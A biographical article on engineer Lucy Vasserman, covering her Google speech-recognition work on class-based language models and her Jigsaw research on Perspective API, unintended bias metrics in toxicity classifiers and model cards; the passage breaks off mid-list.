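# Lucy Vasserman: from speech recognition at Google to Jigsaw's Perspective API

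## Career: from Pomona College to leading engineering at Jigsaw

Lucy Vasserman is a software engineer who joined Google in 2010 and became the lead engineer of Perspective API, a free service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. News sites and forums have used it since 2017 to help their moderators, and developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) later used it to test their models' output. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026. Vasserman has also co-written research papers, first on speech recognition and then on bias in text classifiers. She also co-wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups.

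### Education and first years at Google

Vasserman graduated from Pomona College in California in 2010 with a B.A. in computer science, according to Data Council's *Lucy Vasserman*, a speaker biography from a conference for data engineers. She joined Google the same year, according to RSA Conference's *Lucy Vasserman*, a speaker biography from a security conference. Neither page is dated, and speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, but the two agree where they overlap.

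In her first years at Google, Vasserman did machine learning research and engineering for the Speech Recognition and Google Shopping teams, according to Data Council, which gives no dates for either. Her Google Research profile describes the speech work as language modelling. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, which helps a speech recogniser choose between words that sound alike. Google Research lists two of her papers from this period, one from the Interspeech conference in 2015 and one from an IEEE workshop in 2016. The Shopping work could have come before or after the speech work.

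In autumn 2015 she left product work for a term to teach computer science full-time at Xavier University in New Orleans, a historically Black university. She went through Google in Residence, a programme Google started in 2013 to widen the range of people entering the technology industry by placing engineers in the computer science departments of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Google says postings last from August to December, and the engineers teach first-year students introductory classes in basic coding and debugging, simple data structures and how to find their way around a large code base.

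Both of Vasserman's biographies place her at Xavier University of Louisiana in 2015, but according to the university's *Google in Residence Program Places Veteran Engineer at Xavier* (2018), the programme made its debut on the campus in autumn 2018, with another engineer, Aaron Gable. Vasserman was already publishing from Jigsaw by 2018, so a three-year error on her side is unlikely, and the university's press office may have overlooked an earlier visit. Her interest in teaching went beyond that term, as both biographies also list her on the Board of Advocates of Citizen Schools, a national non-profit that runs career-focused programmes for middle school pupils.

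### The move to Jigsaw

Vasserman moved to Jigsaw in 2016 or 2017. The unit took that name only in 2016, and the earliest dated evidence of her there is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), which lists Jigsaw as the affiliation of all five authors, including Vasserman. Her last speech paper came out in 2016, but papers often appear months after the work is finished, so it does not show that she was still on the speech team that year.

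It is therefore unclear whether she was at Jigsaw when Perspective API opened to the public in February 2017. In an interview six years later for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, she spoke of what "we" had in mind when building the API. That suggests she was there before the launch, though engineers may well say "we" about work their team did before they joined.

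Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a "think/do tank" led by Jared Cohen, who had worked at the US State Department. Eric Schmidt announced the new name and a wider brief in 2016, according to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), a study of Perspective based on interviews and Jigsaw's published material. Jigsaw was to be a "technology incubator" that would work against violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks. For some years it was a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Vasserman still described it that way in *Conversation—AI*, the slides for a 2019 talk in New York. It is now part of Google.

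She joined Conversation AI, a research effort started by Jigsaw and Google's Counter-Abuse Technology Team that uses machine learning to improve online discussion. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective API to a meeting between this group and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. The group concluded that abuse not only upsets people but also makes them stop talking. In support, Jigsaw cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone else harassed. Human moderators could keep a discussion civil, but they had to read every comment, and few sites could pay for that, so Jigsaw used a machine learning model for part of this work.

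### How a comment becomes a score

Perspective API is Conversation AI's main product. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request something from another. With Perspective, a website's software sends text to Jigsaw's servers and receives numbers in return.

The numbers are based on human judgements. Jigsaw collected comments from online discussions and had paid raters decide whether each one was toxic. The 2017 bias paper defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make the reader leave the discussion. Vasserman's slides phrase the same definition as a question to the rater. The wording follows from the group's diagnosis in that it concerns a comment's effect on the reader, not whether the comment is false, illegal or against a site's rules, and it includes no list of forbidden words. Vasserman described the aim as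 classifying "the emotional impact of language".

Jigsaw then trained a classifier, a model that assigns texts to categories, on the labelled comments. The classifier learns which patterns of words go with the label "toxic" and can then score comments that no rater has seen. The score, from 0 to 1, represents the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), which used the service to measure the tone of social media posts, interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic.

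A high score thus predicts agreement among readers that a comment is toxic, and does not measure how bad the comment is. Nine in ten readers may call a remark toxic even if they all consider it minor. A separate attribute, severe toxicity, covers strength, and others cover insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on someone's identity. On one of Vasserman's slides, the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" has a score of 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.1 for severe toxicity. Its score for insult is 0.4, which is oddly low for a sentence that calls someone an idiot, so the figures may be illustrative.

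The website decides what happens next. Rieder and Skop describe three common arrangements: a site can warn commenters before they post, sort the queue so that human moderators first see the comments most likely to be abusive, or publish everything below a chosen score without review. Conversation AI advised against leaving moderation to the software alone because "the models make too many errors". It warned that the classifier misses forms of abuse that were absent from its training data and flags harmless comments that resemble abusive ones.

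### The launch in 2017

Google and Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, presented it as an early-stage technology for publishers who were closing their comment sections because they could not afford to moderate them. The main example was *The New York Times*, whose moderators read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so the paper allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles.

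Four organisations had access to the tool at the start. Roberts (2017) reports in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* that the *Times* and Wikipedia had worked with it for months and had given Jigsaw hundreds of thousands of comments to train its models on. *The Economist* and *The Guardian* had signed up more recently. *The Economist* planned to start with certain blogs and keep its human moderators. From launch day, anyone could ask Jigsaw for access. The first version scored only toxicity, and Conversation AI's page describes it as an alpha model that worked only in English.

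Roberts tried the public demonstration and found both kinds of error. The sarcastic "nice work, libtard" received 4%, while "life's a bitch", which was aimed at nobody, scored very high. Taken as a probability, 4% would mean that only four readers in a hundred minded being called a libtard, which is hard to believe. Lucas Dixon, then a research scientist at Jigsaw, replied that the system would improve with use. He said the goal was to make it good enough that people with something decent to say would no longer hesitate to join in, not to make it perfectly accurate. Dixon also said Jigsaw had found that commenters who saw a high score while typing tended to rewrite their comments more civilly.

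The *Times* then shared 16 million moderated comments dating back to 2007, which Jigsaw used to build a second set of attributes. In June 2017 the newspaper announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to a Fast Company article excerpted by OODA Loop. The service grew far beyond its first four users, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to a VentureBeat headline. *Toxic Bias* (2023), a study of how Perspective scores German, lists Reddit, *El País* and the gaming platform Faceit among Perspective's users and reports that the training data consists of millions of comments in more than 20 languages.

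### Collaborators

Dixon is the central figure among Vasserman's co-authors. He founded engineering and research at Jigsaw and was its chief scientist, according to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*. Rieder and Skop, who interviewed him, call him the founder of Conversation AI. He came to Google from the University of Edinburgh, where he worked on automating mathematical reasoning. He later became a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and co-lead of its People and AI Research group.

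Jeffrey Sorensen and Nithum Thain, colleagues at Jigsaw, wrote the 2017 bias paper with Vasserman, Dixon and John Li. Thain, a software engineer on Conversation AI, has a doctorate in algorithmic game theory and previously taught natural language processing at Berkeley. Daniel Borkan is the first author of *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Vasserman's author page in Webis' computer science bibliography lists the paper's other four authors as Dixon, Sorensen, Thain and Vasserman.

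Two of her papers had co-authors from outside this circle. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* has Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji among its authors, all known for work on the ethics of AI. She also worked with Alyssa Lees and Yi Tay on a 2022 paper about a new multilingual version of Perspective's models.

### Posts at Jigsaw and present position

Vasserman's titles at Jigsaw rose from engineer to head of a department, though the sources do not always match. RSA Conference lists her as a software engineer on Conversation AI who focused on "combating algorithmic bias" and working with users to make the models meet their needs. Data Council described her as "a manager and technical lead" on the team by the time of her 2019 talk. She also increasingly spoke for the project in public. In April 2021 she gave the keynote at a workshop on fairness and accountability at The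 Web Conference, an academic meeting. She told VentureBeat, which identified her only as a Jigsaw engineer, that the unit had looked into detecting toxicity in images and video but would stay with text, where she thought it could do the most good.

Vasserman's most senior recorded title is from June 2023, when Tech Brew introduced her as an engineering manager who "leads engineering and product at Jigsaw". Read literally, that covers the whole unit, including its work on censorship and digital attacks. The Fast Company article from that summer gives her a narrower title, "lead engineer of Perspective". She may have held both roles, or Tech Brew's description may refer only to Perspective, since the interview hardly mentions Jigsaw's other products.

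That article is also the last dated evidence of her position. *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, a summary of it by tedlistens on the technology forum Slashdot, received its first reader comments on 31 July 2023. Her Google Research profile does not cover the years since. It still describes her as a software engineer on Conversation AI, a lower post than the one she held in 2019, although its list of papers runs to 2022.

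Jigsaw's focus has changed since 2019, when Vasserman introduced it as a unit that builds technology "to make the world safer". Jigsaw now describes its purpose as giving people more say in the decisions that affect their lives, and the first two projects on its site use AI to run national focus groups and countywide town hall meetings. Her job title from the summer of 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what she does in December 2026, or of whether she is still at Google.

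## Speech recognition: fitting a language model to each user

Vasserman's two speech recognition papers deal with words that a general language model predicts badly. The 2015 paper covers numbers, dates and prices, and the 2016 paper covers names that matter to a particular user, such as contacts, songs and apps. Both papers are dated because speech recognition has since moved to a different kind of model, but engineers still have to deal with personal names.

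### How a recogniser chose its words

A recogniser of the mid-2010s combined two models. The acoustic model took very short stretches of audio and estimated which speech sounds they contained. The language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was, whatever the audio. A program called the decoder then searched for the word sequence W with the largest product of the two:

P(audio | W) × P(W)

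The names "Jackie" and "Jacki" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot distinguish them and the language model determines the spelling. A general language model will output "Jackie" because more people have that name, even when the speaker has a close friend called Jacki. This example comes from *Scalable dynamic class language modeling*, a Google patent (Scheiner and Aleksic, 2021).

Google's language model was an n-gram model. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a large body of text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. If a run of five never occurs in the text, the model backs off to a shorter run, and eventually to the frequency of the single word. According to *Language Modeling*, a set of Google slides from 2014, the company used more than 200 billion words from its search logs and hundreds of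 years of processor time.

Even that much text contains little about what is on one person's phone. A few names are very common and a great many are rare. Names also have no commonly accepted spelling or pronunciation, as Bruguier, Peng and Beaufays (2016) note in *Learning Personalized Pronunciations for Contact Name Recognition*. If a name is missing from the vocabulary, the recogniser cannot produce it and substitutes a more familiar word. Aleksic, Ghodsi and colleagues (2015), in *Bringing contextual information to google speech recognition*, point out that what people say to a phone depends on things like their location or the options on the screen, which engineers often do not know in advance. Engineers therefore cannot simply add the right phrases beforehand.

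Engineers usually measure such failures by the word error rate. They compare the recogniser's output with a human transcript, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide by the number of words in the transcript. *Personalized Speech Recognition on Mobile Devices* (McGraw, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2016) tested a Google recogniser small enough to run on a phone. Its word error rate was 70.3% on about 1,200 recordings of only contact names. The vocabulary had only 64,000 words, so a larger recogniser on a server would presumably have done better.

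### A slot for a list of words

A class-based language model gets round the shortage of examples by grouping words, an idea that Huang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Phrase-Level Class based Language Model for Mandarin Smart Speaker Query Recognition*, credit to a 1992 paper by Peter Brown and others. Engineers replace each name in the training text with a symbol such as CONTACT. "Call Maria" and "call Ahmed" both become "call CONTACT", and the model learns how often any contact follows "call". A separate list holds the names themselves. The probability of a word is then:

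P(word | history) = P(class | history) × P(word | class)

Here "history" means the preceding words. As an invented example, suppose the probability of CONTACT after "call" is 0.4 and the user has 50 equally likely contacts. Each name has a probability of 1/50, or 0.02, within the class, and therefore 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 after "call". A general model might give a rare name a probability of 0.00001 there, which is 800 times lower. With 500 contacts, each name's probability drops to 0.0008, so a longer list weakens the effect, but each name is still 80 times as likely as in the general model.

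The formula assumes that the choice of word within a class does not depend on the preceding words. Huang and colleagues argue, for example, that the song "Bad Romance" is as likely after "play" as after "listen to". The assumption is less plausible for contacts, since someone may mostly phone their mother and email their manager.

McGraw and colleagues used this method on a phone. They trained their model with a placeholder for contacts and inserted the names of the user's contacts there when a recording came in. With 50 names inserted, the error rate on recordings of names fell from 70.3% to 38.2%. It fell further, to 17.7%, when they also raised the probability of contact names over other words. With only two names inserted, it was 12.8%. On whole commands, such as "Text Jacob" followed by a message, the error rate fell less, from 13.7% to 9.2% with 50 names. Whenever a speaker said a contact's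 name, that name was among those inserted, which makes the test somewhat easier than real use.

### Numbers, times and prices

Replacing words with a class symbol is simple when each word clearly belongs to one class, but numbers are often ambiguous. "Eleven thirty" may be a time (11:30) or a house number (1130), and sometimes the words should stay as they are. Google's earlier system listed the ways of saying each written number, but did not account for context and treated common and rare versions as equally likely. In *Sequence-based Class Tagging for Robust Transcription in ASR* (2015), Vasserman, Schogol and Hall therefore built a tagger that uses the surrounding words to determine which class, if any, a number in the training text belongs to.

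The tagger was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each word in a sentence using the words and labels around it. It learned from 24,246 sentences labelled by hand with 17 tags, including time, year, money, phone number and postal code. About 80% of the words had the tag "none", which also covered numbers inside names, such as "xbox 360". The tagger used both neighbouring words and facts about the number itself, such as whether it was divisible by ten.

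Vasserman and her co-authors then added material that needed no hand labelling. They used search queries to make 200 clusters of phrases that occur in similar contexts. With these clusters, the tagger recognised the "50" in "house for rent under 50" as money and stopped mistaking the "007" in "007 Daniel Craig" for part of an address. They also gave the tagger sentences with small numbers that belong to no class, such as "two items on my todo list", so that it would learn to leave them untagged.

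After tagging, they replaced each number with its class symbol and trained the language model on the result. For each class, they built a small grammar of the ways people say its members, weighted by frequency. When someone asks for an alarm at 11:30, the recogniser marks "eleven thirty" as a time, and a last step converts it to digits. The grammars can also produce numbers that never appeared in the training text, which is essential for phone numbers.

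Vasserman and colleagues compared this system with Google's earlier one on two sets of human-transcribed recordings. One was a sample of ordinary voice searches, with 85,409 words and 1,927 numeric items. The other, with 22,298 words and 3,646 numeric items, contained recordings they chose because they expected the method to help with them. They measured both the word error rate and a numeric error rate, which focuses on mistakes in numbers. The table shows the results for the version with phrase clusters.

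| Test set | Numeric error rate, earlier system | Numeric error rate, with classes | Word error rate, earlier system | Word error rate, with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings rich in numbers | 25.0% | 19.3% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary voice searches | 30.7% | 27.6% | 11.0% | 10.9% |

Numeric errors fell by a relative 23% on the first set and 10% on the second. The second figure better reflects what users would have noticed, and more than a quarter of numbers in that set were still misrecognized. The word error rate for ordinary searches barely changed because few of them contain numbers, but this also shows that the new classes did not worsen recognition of other words.

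A better score for the tagger did not always mean a better recogniser. Phrase clusters slightly lowered the tagger's accuracy score, from 92.5 to 92.3, but cut the numeric error rate on ordinary searches from 29.0% to 27.6%. Combining the clusters with the sentences about small numbers gave the lowest error rate on recordings rich in numbers, 19.1%, but raised the rate on ordinary searches to 28.3%. Vasserman and her co-authors suspected that the model had become too likely to find numbers. *Cross-lingual projection for class-based language models* (2016), which her two co-authors, Schogol and Hall, wrote without her, extended this work by transferring the tagger's knowledge to languages with no labelled classes.

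### Choosing the classes when the query arrives

*Unsupervised Context Learning for Speech Recognition*, a 2016 Google paper by Michaely, Ghodsi and colleagues, distinguishes static classes from dynamic ones. Static classes, such as times and dates, are the same for everyone, so engineers can fill them when they train the model. The system fills dynamic classes during recognition, for example by taking contacts from the user's own list. Gruenstein, Wang and Seneff had already described dynamic classes at MIT in 2005, for a system that filled them from the state of a conversation.

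In these systems, engineers still had to choose the classes before training. To add a class later, such as one for the names a user had given to the lamps at home, they had to mark such names in the training text and retrain the model. Vasserman, Haynor and Aleksic (2016) removed that requirement in *Contextual Language Model Adaptation Using Dynamic Classes*. Their system takes a general model trained without classes and injects the classes when a query arrives. It can use different classes for each client program, each use or even each request.

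The patent by Scheiner and Aleksic, which goes back to an application of June 2016 and cites this paper, sets out a closely related method. Vasserman is not one of the inventors, so her system may have differed in its details. The patent's example is a user who says "play Laby Gama song sent from Ogcar", which an ordinary recogniser would probably turn into "Lady Gaga" and "Oscar". The method runs as follows:

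1. Before any query, engineers prepare a general n-gram model with a symbol for unknown words, meaning words that are rare or outside its vocabulary.
2. The phone sends the recording to the server together with context, such as the user's contacts and song titles.
3. The server compiles a new list for each class, so even a contact added a minute ago is on it.
4. Wherever the model has the unknown-word symbol, the server inserts the symbols SONG and CONTACT as alternatives.
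5. Small language models, one for each class, supply the probability of that class at each point. After "sent from", CONTACT has 0.63 and SONG has 0.31, so CONTACT wins.
6. The decoder goes through the user's contacts and picks the one that sounds most like that part of the recording, which is "Ogcar".

The unknown-word symbol makes the advance choice unnecessary because it can stand for any word the model lacks, including a contact, a song or a kind of name that nobody had considered during training. Being able to reuse a large model is a considerable advantage when training one takes hundreds of years of processor time. The patent's version still needs some preparation, because the small models in step 5 learn from text in which, for example, a symbol has replaced every song title. Adding a new class therefore requires some example sentences, but the engineers don't have to change the large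 model.

According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, knowing a user's preferences can greatly improve accuracy for common commands such as playing music and sending texts, but the abstract gives no error rates. Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested a related system on 735 requests to a smart speaker. Adding classes for songs, singers and videos to a general model cut the error rate from 12.9% to 3.7%, while the rate on ordinary read speech rose slightly, from 11.1% to 11.4%. In *Keyword Spotting for Google Assistant Using Contextual Speech Recognition* (2017), Michaely, Zhang and colleagues at Google used dynamic classes to check whether someone had really said the assistant's trigger phrase. False activations fell by 89%, and the rate of missed phrases rose by 0.15%. These results are good evidence that classes help, but weaker evidence for the 2016 design in particular,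 whose main claimed advantage over earlier class-based models was flexibility.

Two problems limited all such methods, the first being the size of the expanded model. Tencent's catalogue had 20 million songs, and its general model had about 10,000 places where a song could go, so a full expansion would have produced some 200 billion entries. Huang and colleagues avoided this by inserting a much smaller list and correcting the probabilities during decoding. A personal contact list is far too short to cause this problem.

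The other problem was that a recogniser may start to output expected words that nobody said. In their 2016 paper on context learning, Michaely and colleagues addressed this with a different technique, which raises the probability of short phrases that suit the situation. They tested it on users' replies when a phone asked them to confirm something. A hand-picked list of phrases cut the word error rate on these replies from 19.1% to 13.6%, but raised it slightly on general speech, from 12.0% to 12.3%. A smaller set of 60 phrases, which their program selected from past queries, cut the rate on the replies to 11.8% without making recognition of general speech worse. In one test, the technique corrected "Joan Jett" to "change it".

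### Personal names after n-gram models

Researchers later turned to end-to-end models, in which a single neural network converts audio directly into text. These models have no separate n-gram model with slots to fill, so researchers needed another way to add a user's names. In *Class LM and word mapping for contextual biasing in End-to-End ASR* (2020), researchers at Apple kept the idea of classes. They put markers around names in the training transcripts so that the network learned to produce the markers. The system then filled the space between the markers with names from the user's list.

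Another method gives the network the list of names as an extra input. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that, for long lists, a more popular choice was to keep a small separate language model of the user's phrases and add its scores to the network's during decoding. *Neural-FST Class Language Model for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2022) notes that it is hard to set how much weight to give these added scores.

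Google's commercial speech service now leaves much of this to its customers. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, *Introduction to model adaptation*, a developer can send words and phrases that the service should be more likely to recognise, and adjust how strongly it favours them. The service still offers classes.

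## Unintended bias in toxicity classifiers and how to report it

Google's speech recogniser got rare names wrong because its training text contained too few of them. At Jigsaw, Vasserman worked on an error with a similar cause. The training comments for Jigsaw's first toxicity models included many insults with the word "gay" but few ordinary sentences with it, so the models gave high toxicity scores to both.

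### Harmless sentences with high scores

Vasserman showed three such errors in her 2019 slides. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" had a toxicity score of 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" had 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" had 0.46. Most of Perspective's users set their threshold for flagging comments between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's late 2021 article *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged the festival notice and passed the other two.

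Members of the public had found errors of this kind two years before her talk. In the summer of 2017, *Wired* used Perspective scores to map toxic commenting across the United States, and Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, then typed descriptions of people into Perspective to see what it counted as toxic. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low, according to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). Engadget's own tests gave 89% for "I am a black sex worker" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare". The last sentence names no group, so the model also made errors that did not involve identity terms.

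Perspective's toxicity scores also varied with names and types of food. *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a 2017 post on the blog of the language technology project ConceptNet, reports that "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4% and "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" 21%. A sentence about going out for Italian food scored 9%, and one about Mexican food 29%. Perspective's developers later told the blogger that the model had no bias against particular names and that the gap came from how it handled words outside its vocabulary. But the typical names of white Americans were all in the vocabulary, so this explanation doesn't make the scores any fairer to people with names like Shaniqua.

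Critics picked all these sentences, which prove that the errors existed but not how often real commenters ran into them. Jigsaw said at the time that Perspective would "naturally improve over time" (quoted in Roberts, 2017, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*), but the improvement took deliberate changes to the training data.

### Too few ordinary examples

Dixon and colleagues, including Vasserman, looked for the cause in a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not.

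Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a short teaching text, explains that Jigsaw audited the raters' labels and found them correct, but that the data had too few harmless comments with identity terms for the model to learn that the terms themselves were neutral. It also states that most comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. That seems too strong for the Wikipedia data, where the same rough calculation gives 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black". However, a term can mislead a model even when most comments containing it are harmless, if it appears in toxic comments more often than other words do.

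### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

Dixon and colleagues distinguished unintended bias from unfairness. Every classifier has an intended bias. A toxicity model, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores than other comments. Dixon and colleagues said a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. The definition concerns the people a comment mentions, because developers usually don't know who wrote it.

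"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" uses "unfairness" to mean harm to people when a model is used, and the same bias can have different effects depending on the use. If a model gives a high toxicity score to every comment with the word "gay", a site that deletes high-scoring comments will make it hard to discuss anything that involves the word. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with "gay" will appear sooner and other comments later. If the site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may make no difference to commenters. A developer who supplies many sites cannot foresee all these uses, which is a good reason to reduce the bias in the model itself.

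### Adding harmless text

To measure the bias, the team wrote sentence templates and inserted about 50 identity terms into each. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic, whichever term is inserted. The templates produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores must come from the term.

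To reduce the bias, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They assumed that encyclopaedia text was harmless and confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to check whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each version ten times.

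They measured overall quality by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For bias, they also compared error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the model wrongly flags, and the false positive equality difference adds up how far each term's rate lies from the overall rate:

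Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|

The false negative version does the same for toxic comments that the model misses. Lower totals mean more equal treatment.

| Model | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random text | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
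| With balancing text | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The balancing text cut the variation in false positives by 29% and barely affected performance on ordinary comments. The random text did not help, so the gain came from the team's choice of passages. The new text amounted to less than 4% of the original data and needed no human labelling. But much of the bias remained, and the templates tested only terms that the team had thought to list.

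### Why the team abandoned its own metric

Error rates depend on the threshold, and many sites use the scores to sort comments without setting one. AUC needs no threshold, but it can miss bias when calculated for one group at a time. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary model that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Within that group, toxic comments still score above harmless ones, so the AUC is a high 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The bias shows up only when harmless comments about short people are ranked against toxic comments about others.

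They therefore proposed pinned AUC, which is the AUC for a group's comments mixed with an equally large sample of all comments. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two terms.

In March 2019 the same team, with Daniel Borkan as first author, criticized this metric in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon et al., 2019). They showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Each compares a set of toxic comments with a set of harmless ones, and either set can come from the group or from the background (the other comments). Each AUC is weighted by its share of the comparisons, so the weights change with the number of toxic and harmless comments in the group.

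To demonstrate the problem, they deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay". Perspective's first model hadn't changed, but its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made it look less biased. The bias lay in comparisons between harmless sentences about gay people and toxic sentences about others. By a rough calculation, the deletion reduced the weight of those comparisons from a quarter to about a sixth, which is enough to explain the rise. The 2017 results are still valid because exactly half of the original template sentences were toxic for every term, but real comments are rarely so balanced.

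### Five numbers for each group

The replacement was to report the parts separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, defined three AUCs for each group:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means the model cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group are likely to become false positives.
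- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means that abuse involving the group is likely to slip through.

BPSN AUC measures errors like the film festival one. As an invented example, suppose two toxic background comments score 0.90 and 0.60, and two harmless comments naming the group score 0.82 and 0.30. The toxic comment should score higher in each of the four toxic-harmless pairs. It does in every pair except 0.60 and 0.82, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. No threshold can separate the toxic comments from the harmless ones, because any threshold that flags the 0.60 comment also flags the harmless one at 0.82.

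Two further metrics, the Average Equality Gaps (AEGs), compare like with like. The positive AEG compares toxic comments about the group with toxic background comments, and the negative AEG does the same for harmless comments. Each is calculated as:

AEG = 1/2 − P(background comment scores higher than group comment)

If neither set tends to score higher, the probability is one half and the gap is 0. The gap can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that comments about the group tend to score higher. For example, the two harmless comments above scored 0.82 and 0.30. If two harmless background comments scored 0.40 and 0.10, the background comment would score higher in one of the four pairs, so the negative AEG would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

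The AEGs detect score shifts too small to rank harmless comments above toxic ones. Whether such a shift matters depends on how a site uses the scores. All five metrics together can still miss a difference, for example when a group's scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same average and do not overlap with those of the opposite class.

Borkan and colleagues applied the metrics to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences. The sixth version included balancing data of the kind tested in 2017.

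| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The first version did worse than chance on "homosexual", scoring a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. By version 6, most such pairs were in the right order. But the negative AEGs hardly changed, so harmless sentences with words like this still scored higher than other harmless sentences.

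Other researchers also used the three AUCs. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) tested hate speech classifiers with them but reported averages across identity terms, which can hide a very poor result for one group.

### Real comments and a public contest

Templates are simple and cover only the words on a list. *Nuanced Metrics* therefore released about 1.8 million real comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, with toxicity labels from paid raters. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which groups the comment mentioned, by answering questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" These labels catch phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms may miss. The data also confirmed that toxicity rates in real comments differ by the group mentioned. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but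 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people and 15% of those that mentioned men.

The sixth version of the model improved less on these comments than on the templates. It improved for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where the team had added the most balancing text, but changed little on comments of all lengths. Even among the short comments, results did not improve for those about black and Asian people, groups for which the team had added no text. Vasserman calls the results "mixed" in her slides.

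In 2019 Jigsaw used the data for a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Entrants had 1,804,874 comments to train on, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. Overall AUC and the three bias AUCs each made up a quarter of the score. Each bias AUC was combined across groups with a formula that gives the most weight to the worst results, so an entrant could not make up for failing one group by doing very well on another. With the exponent of −5 in the scoring code, two groups with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 have a combined value of about 0.67, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75.

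More than 3,000 teams entered the contest. The winners used BERT, a Google language model that takes account of a word's context, and gave extra weight in training to comments that mentioned identities. OpenAI later included the contest as a task in MLE-bench, its test of how well AI agents do machine learning engineering.

### Model cards

Perspective's users learned of its bias by trying it out, and a developer choosing a model usually had no better method. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, designed the model card as a remedy. They presented the paper at a conference on fairness in January 2019. A card takes up one or two pages and has nine sections:

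1. Model details, such as who made it, when, and which version it is
2. Intended use, including uses the developers advise against
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as demographic groups, cameras or lighting
4. Metrics, and why the developers chose them
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data, or at least its make-up if the data are confidential
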